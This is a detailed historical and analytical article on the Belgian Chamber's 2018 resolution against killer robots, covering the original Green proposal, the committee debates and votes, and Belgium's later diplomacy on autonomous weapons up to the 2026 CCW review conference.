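# Belgium's 2018 parliamentary resolution against killer robots

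## The first proposal, December 2016 to May 2017

On 19 July 2018 the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of Belgium's federal parliament, adopted a resolution on killer robots. The Chamber asked the federal government to work for a worldwide ban on the use of these weapons and to ensure that the Belgian armed forces never deploy them in military operations. The resolution is a request to the government, not a law. It originated in a December 2016 proposal by Benoit Hellings and Wouter De Vriendt, two opposition members from the Green group Ecolo-Groen, who asked for considerably more than the Chamber adopted.

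### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, while diplomats prefer the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, defines autonomy in weapons by two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. An aircraft that takes off, flies and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon so long as a person picks the target and gives the order to fire. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) similarly covers weapons without "meaningful human control" over the critical functions, which means control by a person who understands the weapon and can intervene.

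An armed drone is normally outside the definition, because a remote operator chooses the target and fires. Automatic missile defence is harder to place. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming projectiles, determines by itself whether to act. According to Vandenput and Thiery's (2018) report for the Chamber's defence committee, *visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs*, De Vriendt called it autonomous but not lethal. It is still an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross's test, because it performs both critical functions, though it targets projectiles rather than people.

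Belgium's frigates carry automatic protection systems, which a ban based on the critical functions alone would cover. The socialist member Jacques Chabot favoured the Red Cross definition, but he wanted the committee to read it together with the Red Cross's remarks on context, type of target and range, so that the navy could keep such systems.

### What a resolution can do

A Belgian resolution ends with a list of requests under the words "asks the federal government". The government can ignore them without breaking the law. Members of parliament can question ministers about what they have done, and a minister may find it awkward to have done nothing, but this pressure is only political. A resolution also doesn't create an offence, so it cannot by itself stop a company or a university from building anything, and parliament would have to pass an act to do that.

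After the committee vote of July 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* correctly said that the whole parliament still had to approve the text, but wrongly added that parliament would then have to turn it into law. A resolution is complete once the Chamber has voted for it.

### The international debate by 2016

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, began in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. That month Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on the technology, and in March 2016 he recommended a complete ban. Hellings and De Vriendt (2016) drew heavily on both in *relative à l'interdiction de la recherche, la production, le commerce et l'utilisation*.

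States discussed killer robots in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the 2016 meeting, according to UNA-UK's *Momentum builds for ban on killer robots, but progress is slow*, the number of states in favour of a preventive ban rose to 14, and all the states present recommended a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. The CCW's review conference set it up in December 2016. None of the 14 was a member of the European Union, and none was among the countries that Hellings and De Vriendt listed as investing heavily in the research: China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom. The CCW decides by consensus, so objections from such states could stop a treaty there.

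De Vriendt later told the committee that the CCW's members would examine a possible worldwide ban from August 2017. The group's remit was more modest. It was to work on a definition, security risks, and ethical and legal questions, according to *visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (Buysrogge, Miller and colleagues, 2018), the text with which the governing parties replaced the Greens' proposal.

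Two parliaments had already taken a position. One was the European Parliament, which on 27 February 2014 called on the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The call was part of a resolution on armed drones. The Belgian Greens' proposal cited the call for a ban, while the governing parties' proposal cited a passage on bringing armed drones under arms control.

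The Icelandic parliament, the Althingi, adopted its resolution on killer robots in 2016. The proposal was still pending in March of that year, when IIIM (2016), an Icelandic institute for research on intelligent machines, urged members to support it. Althingi's *Svar utanríkisráðherra við fyrirspurn frá Katrínu Jakobsdóttur um eftirfylgni við þingsályktun* (2017) is the foreign minister's reply to a member who asked what the government had done about the resolution. It shows that the wording is milder than a ban, since the resolution concerns support for plans and talks about an international ban on producing and using such weapons. The minister answered that Iceland would attend the Geneva meeting and would first explore a common Nordic position.

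### Landmines and cluster munitions

Members of every camp were proud of Belgium's record on banning weapons. The country stopped producing antipersonnel mines in 1990, banned their transfer in 1993 and in 1995 became the first to outlaw them comprehensively, according to The Monitor's *Belgium Mine Ban Policy*. According to Landmine Monitor (2001), the 1995 ban covered production, procurement, sale, export, use and stockpiling. The international treaty followed in 1997, after a conference declaration in Brussels that June. In 2006, Belgium also banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, two years before the 2008 treaty against them. In March 2007 it became the first country to ban investment in their producers, according to The Monitor.

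Hellings and De Vriendt concluded that a small country can get others to follow by moving first. They recalled that Belgium had led a group of 40 states on landmines, working with the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. The governing parties cited the same two bans in 2018, though Buysrogge and colleagues date the first to 1996 and the Belgian Foreign Ministry dates it to 1995.

The precedent of Belgium's bans on landmines and cluster munitions is weaker than its popularity suggests. Those bans were laws, whereas both proposals on killer robots were for resolutions. Landmines and cluster munitions had also been killing civilians for decades, so campaigners could point to the victims. The CCW's October 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Hellings and De Vriendt also invoked, is a closer model for banning a weapon that nobody has yet used. States agreed to it based on expert reports,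 before any army had used the lasers in battle.

### The proposal of Hellings and De Vriendt

The two members and five colleagues from their group signed the proposal on 20 October 2016. The Chamber published it as DOC 54 2219 on 12 December, the day the CCW's review conference opened. They used Heyns's definition: weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Elsewhere they wrote of attacks without *meaningful* human intervention, a broader description that would also cover a weapon with a person nominally in charge.

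They conceded that no such weapon existed yet, but they saw technology moving towards one. The American X-47B, a prototype drone, could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, though it carried no weapons. A South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North could identify people and shoot at them, but only after an operator ordered it to fire.

The proposal contained two requests to the government:

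- to take an active part in the international talks without delay, and to argue at the CCW's review conferences for negotiations on a protocol that would preventively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons;
- to introduce a complete national ban on their development, production and use, so that the defence, justice and interior departments could not have them.

Hellings and De Vriendt mentioned justice and the interior because they feared that police forces would use the weapons against demonstrators. They pointed out that police officers, unlike soldiers in battle, may kill only as a last resort. Adopting the second request would not in itself have banned the weapons. It would only have placed a political obligation on the ministers who were to prepare the ban.

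The proposal also had a drafting flaw. Its title announced a ban on research, production, trade and use, but its requests mentioned neither research nor trade. A recital even included an assurance that robotics research could continue, for instance on unarmed observation drones and mine-clearing robots. The word "research" in the title was what worried the governing parties most.

### The case for a ban

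The central argument is moral. Hellings and De Vriendt followed Heyns in holding that a human being must make the decision to kill and bear its weight, and that leaving it to a machine offends human dignity. Better technology does not answer this objection, because even a robot that never broke the laws of war would still be choosing whom to kill.

Their legal arguments do depend on what machines can do. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian. In many current wars, fighters wear no uniform and mix with the population, so a soldier has to judge from behaviour whether someone is taking part in the hostilities. The authors doubted that a machine could judge intentions in this way. They borrowed an example from Human Rights Watch in which a robot sentry has shot an intruder once and must work out whether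 the person is badly wounded, lightly wounded or pretending. If it cannot tell, it may fire again at someone who is no longer a threat.

Proportionality requires comparing the civilian harm an attack is likely to cause with the military advantage it is likely to bring. Hellings and De Vriendt conceded that their opponents could answer part of this problem, because software for estimating collateral damage already existed. Its supporters said it accounted for a weapon's precision, the reach of the blast, the likely presence of civilians and the structure of the building. No comparable method existed for military advantage, which changes during a battle, and supporters of autonomous weapons claimed only that one was possible in theory. Hellings and De Vriendt also quoted the Red Cross's 2011 judgement that programming a truly autonomous weapon to respect the laws of war was a monumental challenge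 and might prove impossible.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check beforehand whether a new weapon is lawful, a process called a legal weapons review. Hellings and De Vriendt described this duty at some length but did not explain why it would fail to stop an unlawful autonomous weapon, which is the first question that anyone who thinks existing law suffices would raise.

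They also considered who could be held responsible for a robot's crimes. A commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes that he could have foreseen and prevented, but he may not understand the robot well enough to foresee what it will do, and he cannot punish it. A programmer or manufacturer would be liable only for deliberately designing it to commit crimes, and few of the many people who contribute to the product would have an overview of it. So a robot could kill unlawfully and leave the victim's family with nobody to take to court. Heyns concluded that using a weapon for which nobody can be held responsible should itself count as unlawful.

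Supporters of the weapons replied that robots spare soldiers' lives and do not kill from fear or rage. The proposal answered the second point by arguing that Portuguese soldiers in the Carnation Revolution and East German guards at the Berlin Wall had held their fire because they were human, and that a dictator with robots would not have to worry about a mutiny.

Hellings and De Vriendt's most dramatic example was the false alarm of 26 September 1983. The new Soviet warning system, Oko, reported with a very high stated reliability that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. They wrote that he was under orders to pass the alarm to his superiors, chose not to, and so prevented a nuclear counter-attack, and that without him the world would now be a nuclear desert.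 This overstates his role, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to strike back. Oko was also a warning system, not a weapon. The episode does support the narrower claim needed to argue for a ban, which is that a machine can be wrong even when its stated reliability is high, and a person with some general knowledge of the world may notice.

### The committee debate of 10 May 2017

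Five months passed before the defence committee discussed the proposal. Presenting it, De Vriendt cited a recent Ipsos survey in which 63% of Belgians were clearly opposed to killer robots. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* says the survey used an online panel with about 500 respondents in Belgium and was accurate to within five percentage points, so it is safe to conclude that a majority was opposed. But the survey asked about using the weapons in war, so it is poor evidence of opinion on research or production, where the members were to disagree. Across all the countries surveyed, 56% were opposed, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). That later release also gives a figure of 63% for Belgium, but it comes from a repeat of the survey at the end of 2018 and so cannot be De Vriendt's source.

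Peter Buysrogge spoke for N-VA, the Flemish nationalist party, which governed with MR, CD&V and Open Vld. He credited the Greens with putting the subject on the agenda and did not reject a ban. He said he assumed they did not want to hamper research and development, but he found their definitions too loose to show what the proposal would cover. He wanted the committee to hear scientists and ethicists before he took a position on the substance.

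Hellings agreed at once and suggested also inviting companies that work on artificial intelligence. He went further than the written proposal, claiming that industry could already build weapons that choose and strike their own targets, and that prototypes existed in the laboratories of large companies and of armies, mainly English-speaking ones. Julie Fernandez Fernandez of the francophone socialists (PS) supported him and recalled Belgium's part in the fight against "dirty weapons".

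De Vriendt answered the worry that a ban would harm research by saying that more than 3,000 scientists in artificial intelligence and robotics had called for one, and would hardly have done so if they expected it to damage their work. He compared it to the treaty on chemical weapons, which forbids military use and leaves civilian chemistry alone. The comparison is weaker than he thought, because a chemical weapon is a substance that inspectors can look for, while the software that lets a drone recognise a person may be much the same in a rescue service as in an army.

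## How the governing parties replaced the text, January to July 2018

On 6 December 2017 the defence committee held the hearing that Buysrogge had requested, and the defence ministry opposed a ban. The committee returned to the Greens' proposal on 24 January 2018. No member defended killer robots. Karolien Grosemans (N-VA), who chaired the committee, saw broad agreement that machines must not kill people without anyone being held responsible. The members disagreed about research and about whether they could ban a weapon that had no agreed definition.

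### The dispute over research

Tim Vandenput of Open Vld, the Flemish liberals, argued that the same technology can serve both civilians and armies, which is known as dual use. He said that the internet came out of work for the American defence department in the 1960s, and that fortunately nobody had banned that research. When the committee met again on 30 May, he added the example of a display screen, which can be used on a desk or in a cockpit or tank. He also thought that a state could not stop research, because research happens mainly in companies, often small firms that grew out of university projects.

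These examples are arguments against a general ban on research, but the Greens did not want such a ban. According to Vandenput and Thiery, Hellings answered that the proposal affected research only if it led to fully autonomous weapons. Hendrik Bogaert of CD&V, the Flemish Christian democrats, raised a more serious difficulty when he pointed out that the line between civilian and military research is not always clear.

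The governing parties also saw advantages in the weapons technology itself. Buysrogge said that automation could make weapons more precise and so prevent human errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. Bogaert said that people sometimes behave more inhumanely than a rational machine would. De Vriendt replied that the drawbacks outweighed any gain in precision, and that autonomous weapons would make it easier to resort to deadly force because the human toll of using it would fall.

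Vandenput's weaker argument was that even a robot that decided to kill would be running software designed by people. This is true of any computer, and it does not address the Greens' worry that no person would have decided to kill that particular victim.

### Fourteen amendments and no vote

By the end of May the opposition had submitted fourteen amendments, ten from the Greens and four from Chabot and his colleagues. Chabot wanted to add the Red Cross definition to the proposal. The Greens narrowed both of their requests to weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions. They also added a reference to the German coalition agreement of February 2018, whose parties wanted a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons outside human control.

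Two of the Greens' amendments dealt with research. One added a request that the government ensure a ban on development would not apply to research on civilian autonomous technology or on weapons over which a human operator keeps meaningful control. The other removed "research" and "trade" from the title, leaving development, production and use.

As written, this largely met the objection. But Buysrogge asked what "development" meant, and De Vriendt replied that research into fully autonomous weapons remained unacceptable if it led to the development of a killer robot. He thus took back part of the concession, because researchers cannot always know where their work will lead.

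Hellings assured the members that the army could still buy weapons that use artificial intelligence, for instance to search for targets, so long as a person made the final decision to kill. Later in the same meeting, however, he described the aim as a universal ban on using artificial intelligence for military and police purposes, which would have ruled out those weapons too. He probably meant only fully autonomous weapons, but members who already found the definitions too loose had some reason to be uneasy.

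Human Rights Watch had published an appeal that day urging parliament to vote yes. It said Belgium accepted that the laws of war were written for humans, not machines, but had not publicly supported negotiating a treaty. By its count, 26 countries already supported a ban, and in April Austria and other states had called for negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch also recalled that the defence minister, Steven Vandeput, had said in 2015 that the prospect of such weapons gave him "cold shivers", although his ministry had since opposed a ban.

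The appeal mentioned 116 Belgian scientists and other experts who had signed a statement against the weapons, while De Vriendt gave the committee a figure of 88. Human Rights Watch also expected parliament to vote on 30 May, but only the defence committee was discussing the proposal, and it did not vote. Buysrogge and Bogaert proposed further talks to reach a consensus, and Hellings welcomed the offer.

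### The governing parties' own text

On 15 June, Buysrogge and five other members from the four governing parties signed a proposal of their own, which the Chamber printed on 27 June as DOC 54 3203. In their explanation, they called killer robots unworthy of a civilised country. They wanted to stop the Belgian armed forces from using them to kill people in war, but they did not want to slow research. They also wrote that Belgium need not wait for other countries to decide. This was a change for Vandenput, one of the signatories, who had told the committee on 30 May that he would rather wait for an internationally agreed definition.

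The Chamber later adopted the requests without changing a word. As they stand in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), they ask the federal government:

1. to take part in the international working groups, particularly under the CCW, in order to work towards an internationally recognised definition of killer robots and to determine which weapons will fall under it;
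2. to work in international forums, together with like-minded countries, for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones;
3. to ensure that the Belgian armed forces never deploy killer robots in military operations;
4. to support the development and use of robot technology for civilian purposes.

The drafting was hasty in places. The French version dates the treaty on cluster munitions to 2018 instead of 2008, and nobody corrected the error before the final vote.

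### Whether "ban" includes production

On 4 July the committee decided by 9 votes to 2 to work from the governing parties' text. Hellings regretted that the parties had brought a new proposal after four meetings on his instead of amending it. He said theirs was narrower because it covered only the use of killer robots, and only use by the Belgian armed forces in military operations. The police could therefore still have them, and a Belgian company or university could develop one and sell it to a buyer other than the Belgian army.

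He was right about production and about users in request 3, but the worldwide ban in request 2 is not limited to armies, Belgian or otherwise.

Bogaert replied that the word "ban" also covered production and military research and development. Alain Top of sp.a, the Flemish socialists, asked why the text did not explicitly include production and possession, as Belgium had done with landmines. Bogaert repeated his reading. Buysrogge said that a worldwide ban on use included production, and that an army forbidden to deploy killer robots was obviously also forbidden to buy or possess them.

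Buysrogge's argument is convincing for purchases by the army, which would have little reason to buy a weapon it could never use. It isn't convincing for production, because a country can make weapons for export. States also went on producing chemical weapons for decades after the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war.

Bogaert's interpretation depends on separating military from civilian research, but five weeks earlier he had told the committee that this was not always possible. If the governing parties did mean to ban military development, their position was close to the Greens' amended proposal, and it is unclear why they left the ban out of the requests. Members' statements in committee may help to show what they intended, but a minister who wished to permit production could point to the word "use".

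Richard Miller of MR, the francophone liberals, claimed that the resolution would make it impossible to export killer robots from Belgium. No resolution could do that, and this one addressed the federal government, whereas Belgium's regional governments license arms exports. Miller also argued that the text's support for civilian robotics made it clear that military options were excluded, and that a political resolution could not be clearer in the circumstances.

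Yet Miller co-signed a more far-reaching text, which the Chamber printed the next day as DOC 54 3219. Miller, Thiéry and Jadin (2018), in *Proposition de résolution portant à une contribution active de la Belgique*, proposed to prohibit Belgian financing of the manufacture and acquisition of lethal autonomous weapons, and consequently their possession and use. They envisaged an international ban in the form of a sixth protocol to the CCW. They took "autonomy" to imply no human supervision, unpredictable actions and an ability to adapt to a changing environment. Their definition did not cover weapons already in service. The resolution that the Chamber adopted two weeks later contains no definition and nothing on financing.

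The table compares the adopted resolution with the Greens' proposal as they first tabled it.

| | Greens' proposal, December 2016 | Adopted resolution, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Ban in the title, but not in the requests | No ban; support for civilian robotics |
| Production | Worldwide and national ban | Not mentioned; Bogaert and Buysrogge said that "ban" covered it |
| Trade | Ban in the title, but not in the requests | Not mentioned |
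| Use | Worldwide and national ban | Worldwide ban; no deployment by the Belgian armed forces in military operations |
| Police | Covered, through the justice and interior departments | Not covered by request 3; a worldwide ban might cover them |
| National law | Request for a complete national ban | No request for one |

### Three weapons under the adopted wording

The resolution's title refers to a ban on the use of killer robots and armed drones by the Belgian armed forces. However, Request 3, the only one about what those forces may deploy, covers only killer robots. It therefore doesn't apply to a drone whose missiles a pilot fires from the ground, although the title appears to forbid such a drone.

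Request 2 is less clear. In the Dutch version, "fully automated" stands before "killer robots and armed drones", so it may describe both or only the robots. If it describes only the robots, Belgium must seek a worldwide ban on all armed drones. In the French version, "totalement automatisés" comes at the end, so it must apply to the drones and may also apply to the robots. The only reading that fits both versions limits the ban on drones to fully automated ones. Buysrogge confirmed this reading in committee, where he spoke of automated killer robots and automated armed drones.

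The air force may therefore have its drone without going against any of the four requests. Hellings, suspecting a connection, asked whether the new text was related to the February 2018 vote in which the Chamber's committee on military purchases approved buying drones that could be armed. Vandenput and Thiery record no answer. The defence committee later approved a resolution to arm the drones, according to the Belga News Agency's *Belgian parliament committee approves plan to arm military drones*.

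A frigate's automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross's test, but the resolution leaves the definition of a killer robot to international talks. Buysrogge and colleagues described killer robots as systems that might one day kill people mechanically. A system that shoots down missiles does not fit that description, so the navy can probably keep it. But if the states in Geneva agreed on a definition based only on the critical functions, the government would have promised never to deploy a weapon already on its ships.

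Any plausible definition of a killer robot includes a weapon that learns from experience and chooses human beings as its targets. Under the text, the government should seek a worldwide ban on the use of such a weapon and keep it out of Belgian military operations. But the text includes no request to stop a Belgian company from building the weapon and selling it abroad, or to keep it from the Belgian police until a worldwide ban exists. It also uses the term "fully automated", which can describe a machine that only follows fixed rules. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a self-learning weapon is autonomous and not automated, although that would defeat the plain purpose of the text.

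### The votes

The committee unanimously approved the recitals and the request to join the international talks. The other three requests passed with 9 votes in favour and 4 abstentions, and the whole text passed with 9 in favour, 1 against and 3 abstentions. The Greens' proposal lapsed together with its amendments. Stéphane Crusnière of the PS called the new text a step backwards and said that pushing the old one aside undermined the consensus.

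In the plenary session on 19 July nobody voted against. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu analytique* (2018) gives 126 votes in favour and 12 abstentions. The names are in the roll call, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones*. Hellings and De Vriendt, who had brought the matter to parliament, both abstained, while nine other members of their group voted in favour. The remaining abstainers were:

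- Alain Top (sp.a) and Jacques Chabot (PS);
- Raoul Hedebouw and Marco Van Hees of the far-left PTB-GO!;
- Filip Dewinter, Barbara Pas and Jan Penris of the far-right Vlaams Belang;
- Hendrik Vuye and Veerle Wouters, who sat as a group of two;
- Aldo Carcaci of the right-wing Parti Populaire.

Only Top and Chabot spoke before the vote. Top said his group agreed with the content and his own abstention was symbolic, because the text went much less far than the Greens' original. He still wanted a total ban and complained that all this work had produced so little. Like Hellings in committee, he compared the resolution to Belgium's policy of hosting nuclear weapons while arguing abroad for a ban on their use. Chabot also called the text minimalist. He referred to the general debate, where he had explained why his group would vote for it and why he would not, for reasons of form and substance.

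Hellings and De Vriendt did not explain their position at the vote, but their motive is fairly clear from Hellings's criticism in committee. The abstentions from the far right and the far left are harder to interpret, and it would be a mistake to count all twelve abstentions as demands for a stronger ban.

### Mistaken reports of the result

The cover of the governing parties' proposal is dated 27 June. The committee voted a week later, and the Chamber voted on 19 July. Some accounts mistakenly date the vote to 27 June.

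One member opposed the resolution in committee and twelve abstained in plenary, so PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, was wrong to announce that it had passed "with unanimous consent". PAX also said that the Belgian parliament had voted to ban killer robots, but the resolution banned nothing, and PAX itself went on to describe it correctly as a call on the government. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots overstated the committee vote by quoting Bogaert as saying that "the political decision has been made". Given the government's majority, that was a fair forecast of the plenary vote, but whether ministers would act remained open.

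PAX had worked for the resolution with its Flemish sister organisation, Pax Christi Flanders. It had spoken at the defence committee's hearing in December 2017 and cooperated with the Belgian scientists who publicly supported a ban. This campaigning probably helped keep the subject on the agenda. It had less influence on the wording. The international campaign to which PAX belonged sought a ban on development, production and use, but the governing parties did not mention development or production in their requests.

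The resolution also had precedents in other parliaments. Iceland's parliament had adopted a similar resolution in 2016, and PAX itself has reported that the European Parliament called for a ban in 2014. On 5 July 2018, between the two Belgian votes, the European Parliament voted 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, to call for urgent negotiations on an international ban. Hellings had told the committee in May 2017 that his proposal brought the subject before parliament for the first time, which can only be true of Belgium. De Vriendt had mentioned the 2014 European and 2016 Icelandic precedents at the same meeting.

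The Belgian Chamber may still have been the first national parliament to ask that its own country's armed forces never deploy killer robots, since Iceland has no army and the European Parliament does not command one.

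## What Belgium did after the vote, 2018 to 2026

In August 2018, a month after the Chamber's vote, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW's members negotiate a binding treaty to keep the critical functions of weapons under meaningful human control. Belgium did not co-sponsor the proposal, although doing so would have been the most direct way to act on request 2, which asked the government to work with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban. In October 2026, Belgium was one of seven states that formally proposed negotiating a treaty.

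### A declaration or a treaty

In March 2019 Didier Reynders, then minister of foreign affairs and defence, issued a press release committing Belgium to preventing the introduction of lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Brussels Times, he called them a "humanitarian and ethical problem" and said the first challenge was to agree on an international definition. He hoped for an approach with wide and varied enough support among countries to have a real effect. This suggests he had little interest in a treaty that the main military powers would refuse to sign.

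Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg submitted a joint paper to the CCW meeting that month. Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence?*, a survey of European positions for PAX, quote the four characteristics that the three countries considered problematic in a lethal weapon. Any one of them was enough:

- the weapon can go through a whole targeting cycle, with the final aim of applying lethal force, without human intervention;
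- it can switch to lethal mode without human intervention;
- nobody can interrupt or deactivate its autonomous mode;
- it can redefine its mission or objective without human intervention.

This concretely answered request 1, on the definition of killer robots. The list applies to lethal weapons, so a frigate's automatic missile defence would probably fall outside it. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires would also fall outside it, unless its autonomous mode had one of the other faults.

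The three countries were less definite about the remedy. They wanted every state to review weapons for legality, as Belgium already did, and suggested adding a strong political declaration "and/or" a dedicated legal instrument. Belgium told the meeting that reviews alone were insufficient and that it aimed to prohibit weapons incompatible with legal, humanitarian or ethical standards. Because a political declaration is not legally binding, Belgium was seeking a prohibition but was willing to accept something weaker than a ban treaty.

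Other European states were clearer. At the same meeting, Austria called binding limits indispensable and said it was ready to start negotiating, while Estonia was not convinced that a new treaty was needed. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) also did not count Belgium among the states calling for a treaty. Belgian officials had acknowledged in November 2019 that a prohibition needed international support, but they had not explicitly proposed negotiating new law. The government could still claim to be following request 2, because the Chamber had not specified that the ban had to be a treaty.

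In 2019 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts also agreed on eleven guiding principles. Belgium proposed the one on human-machine interaction, meaning the ways people control a weapon from its design to its use. In *Belgium to chair group of experts on the normative framework*, the foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) later called this principle the keystone of the future rules. Human Rights Watch said the eleven principles were merely meant to guide the states' own deliberations. Belgium had helped make human control central to the discussion, but the principle did not prohibit any weapon.

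### Belgium in the chair

A new federal government, this time including the Greens, took a stronger position. In their coalition agreement of 30 September 2020, the parties promised that Belgium would take the initiative in seeking a regulatory framework for fully autonomous weapons, aiming for an international ban. Brabant was deputy director of GRIP, a Brussels peace research centre that had just joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Robots tueurs*, Brabant (2020) doubted that the CCW could deliver a ban, because about ten states opposed negotiations and the convention works by consensus. He concluded that Belgium would soon have to consider other forums.

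Belgium instead took the chair of the expert group on 15 April 2021. In Le Soir's *Carte blanche* (2021), published on 4 May, 15 organisations called for a ban before it was too late. But a chair has to find wording that every delegation can accept, which is hard to do while leading a campaign for a ban that several of them oppose.

The Belgian ambassador, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could not secure agreement on a substantive report. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. Pecsteen had to issue the draft as a chair's summary under his own responsibility, so the CCW's review conference in December 2021 had little substantive material to work from.

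### The proposal for a sixth protocol

After the chairmanship, Belgium worked increasingly with states that wanted new rules. In a working paper for the CCW (2022), it and 22 other states asked the expert group to recognise that the human element is central to the use of force. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a presentation by a Belgian foreign ministry official (Schelstraete, 2025), Belgium co-sponsored resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly from 2023. It was one of 16 states that submitted the 2024 draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and one of 21 that submitted the 2025 draft. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so a single country cannot block them, but they do not legally prohibit weapons.

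In its *Statements for debates in thematic clusters* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, Belgium insisted that decisions involving the use of force remain under meaningful human control. It now spoke of resolving the remaining differences in "subsequent negotiations on an instrument". Belgium went further in Geneva the next month, when it and 41 other members, including France, Germany and Italy, said in a paper to the CCW (2025) that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the expert group's draft, known as the rolling text.

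The rolling text follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently cannot comply with the laws of war, and restrict the design and use of others. Some weapons that select and attack targets by themselves could therefore remain lawful. Schelstraete lists this approach among Belgium's own priorities, although the Chamber had asked for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots without dividing them into permitted and forbidden types. The diplomats go further than the Chamber in one respect, because they want the rules to cover development as well as use.

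During the 2026 talks, the Belgian delegation became impatient with the search for wording that nobody would oppose. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and wanted an instrument with real added value. In September, the expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, after the United States and Russia pushed to weaken them.

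The following month Belgium joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a sixth CCW protocol. Løvold (2026) describes the plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates new rules. An expert group would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The seven states proposed to build on the elements agreed in September and did not list specific prohibitions. A protocol binds the states that join it, so the proposal settled the question Belgium had left open in 2019.

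The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference did not adopt the seven states' plan. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) adds that the regulations they suggest could be binding or optional.

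Belgium's position by then was much stronger than in 2019, but the result was no more binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking firmer language. The plan had failed because of the consensus rule, much as Brabant had feared six years earlier. Belgium's latest proposal had again kept the negotiations inside the CCW.

### The Estonian-led combat robot

The armed forces had to consider the resolution within months of the vote. Later in 2018, Estonia launched a project with Latvia and Finland for a European ground robot, and the office of Defence Minister Steven Vandeput confirmed that Belgium was interested. Major General Marc Thys, who commanded the land forces, said in The Brussels Times' *Ministry of Defence interested in robot project* that soldiers sometimes had to carry at least 30 kilos and that "an intelligent mule" would help them. He acknowledged that such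 a machine might also carry weapons.

Thys said that the army wanted to keep away from killer robots and would obviously stay within parliament's decision. This is modest evidence that the resolution had some influence, because a general treated a non-binding request as a limit. The limit was also easy to accept, because an armed robot that a soldier fires by remote control is not fully autonomous, so request 3 did not rule it out.

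The Brussels Times wrote that parliament had prohibited the deployment of killer robots and armed drones, but the resolution was only a request. The newspaper added that the restriction might apply only to fully automated systems. Alexander Mattelaer, a defence expert at the Egmont Institute in Brussels, said that someone could interfere with the robot's communications. A remotely fired weapon may then become useless, which gives armies a reason to let it continue by itself. Schelstraete includes resistance to electronic warfare among supporters' arguments for autonomous weapons.

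### Arming the SkyGuardians

Belgium's large drones raised the question more immediately. After the Chamber's purchasing committee approved armable drones in February 2018, the army chose the American MQ-9B SkyGuardian and ordered four. The Brussels Times' *Belgium finally agrees to arm its drone fleet* dates the purchase to 2019 and attributes it to Vandeput, though Reynders was defence minister by March 2019. Vandeput had kept open the option of arming them.

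In October 2022 the army advised that it saw no legal or ethical objection to arming the drones. The following year the Chamber's defence committee was about to vote on a resolution urging the government to do so. The Brussels Times' *Belgium delays decision on arming future drones* reports that Open Vld, MR, CD&V, Les Engagés (francophone centrists), N-VA and Vlaams Belang were set to vote in favour. Tim Vandenput's party had first written the resolution as a request for a study, then changed it into a call for an immediate decision. Vandenput withdrew it from the vote to leave time for reflection and let the next government use the debate.

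Supporters of armed drones cited the war in Ukraine and Azerbaijan's recapture of Nagorno-Karabakh among their main arguments, since drones had proved decisive in both. Denis Ducarme of MR added that Spain, Italy, France and Germany were arming their drones. Guillaume Defossé of Ecolo, the francophone Greens, answered that drones create a climate of terror for civilians and that Belgium should not copy other countries simply because of their choices. His reply is sound, but it does not address the military argument that Belgian soldiers would be worse protected without the weapons.

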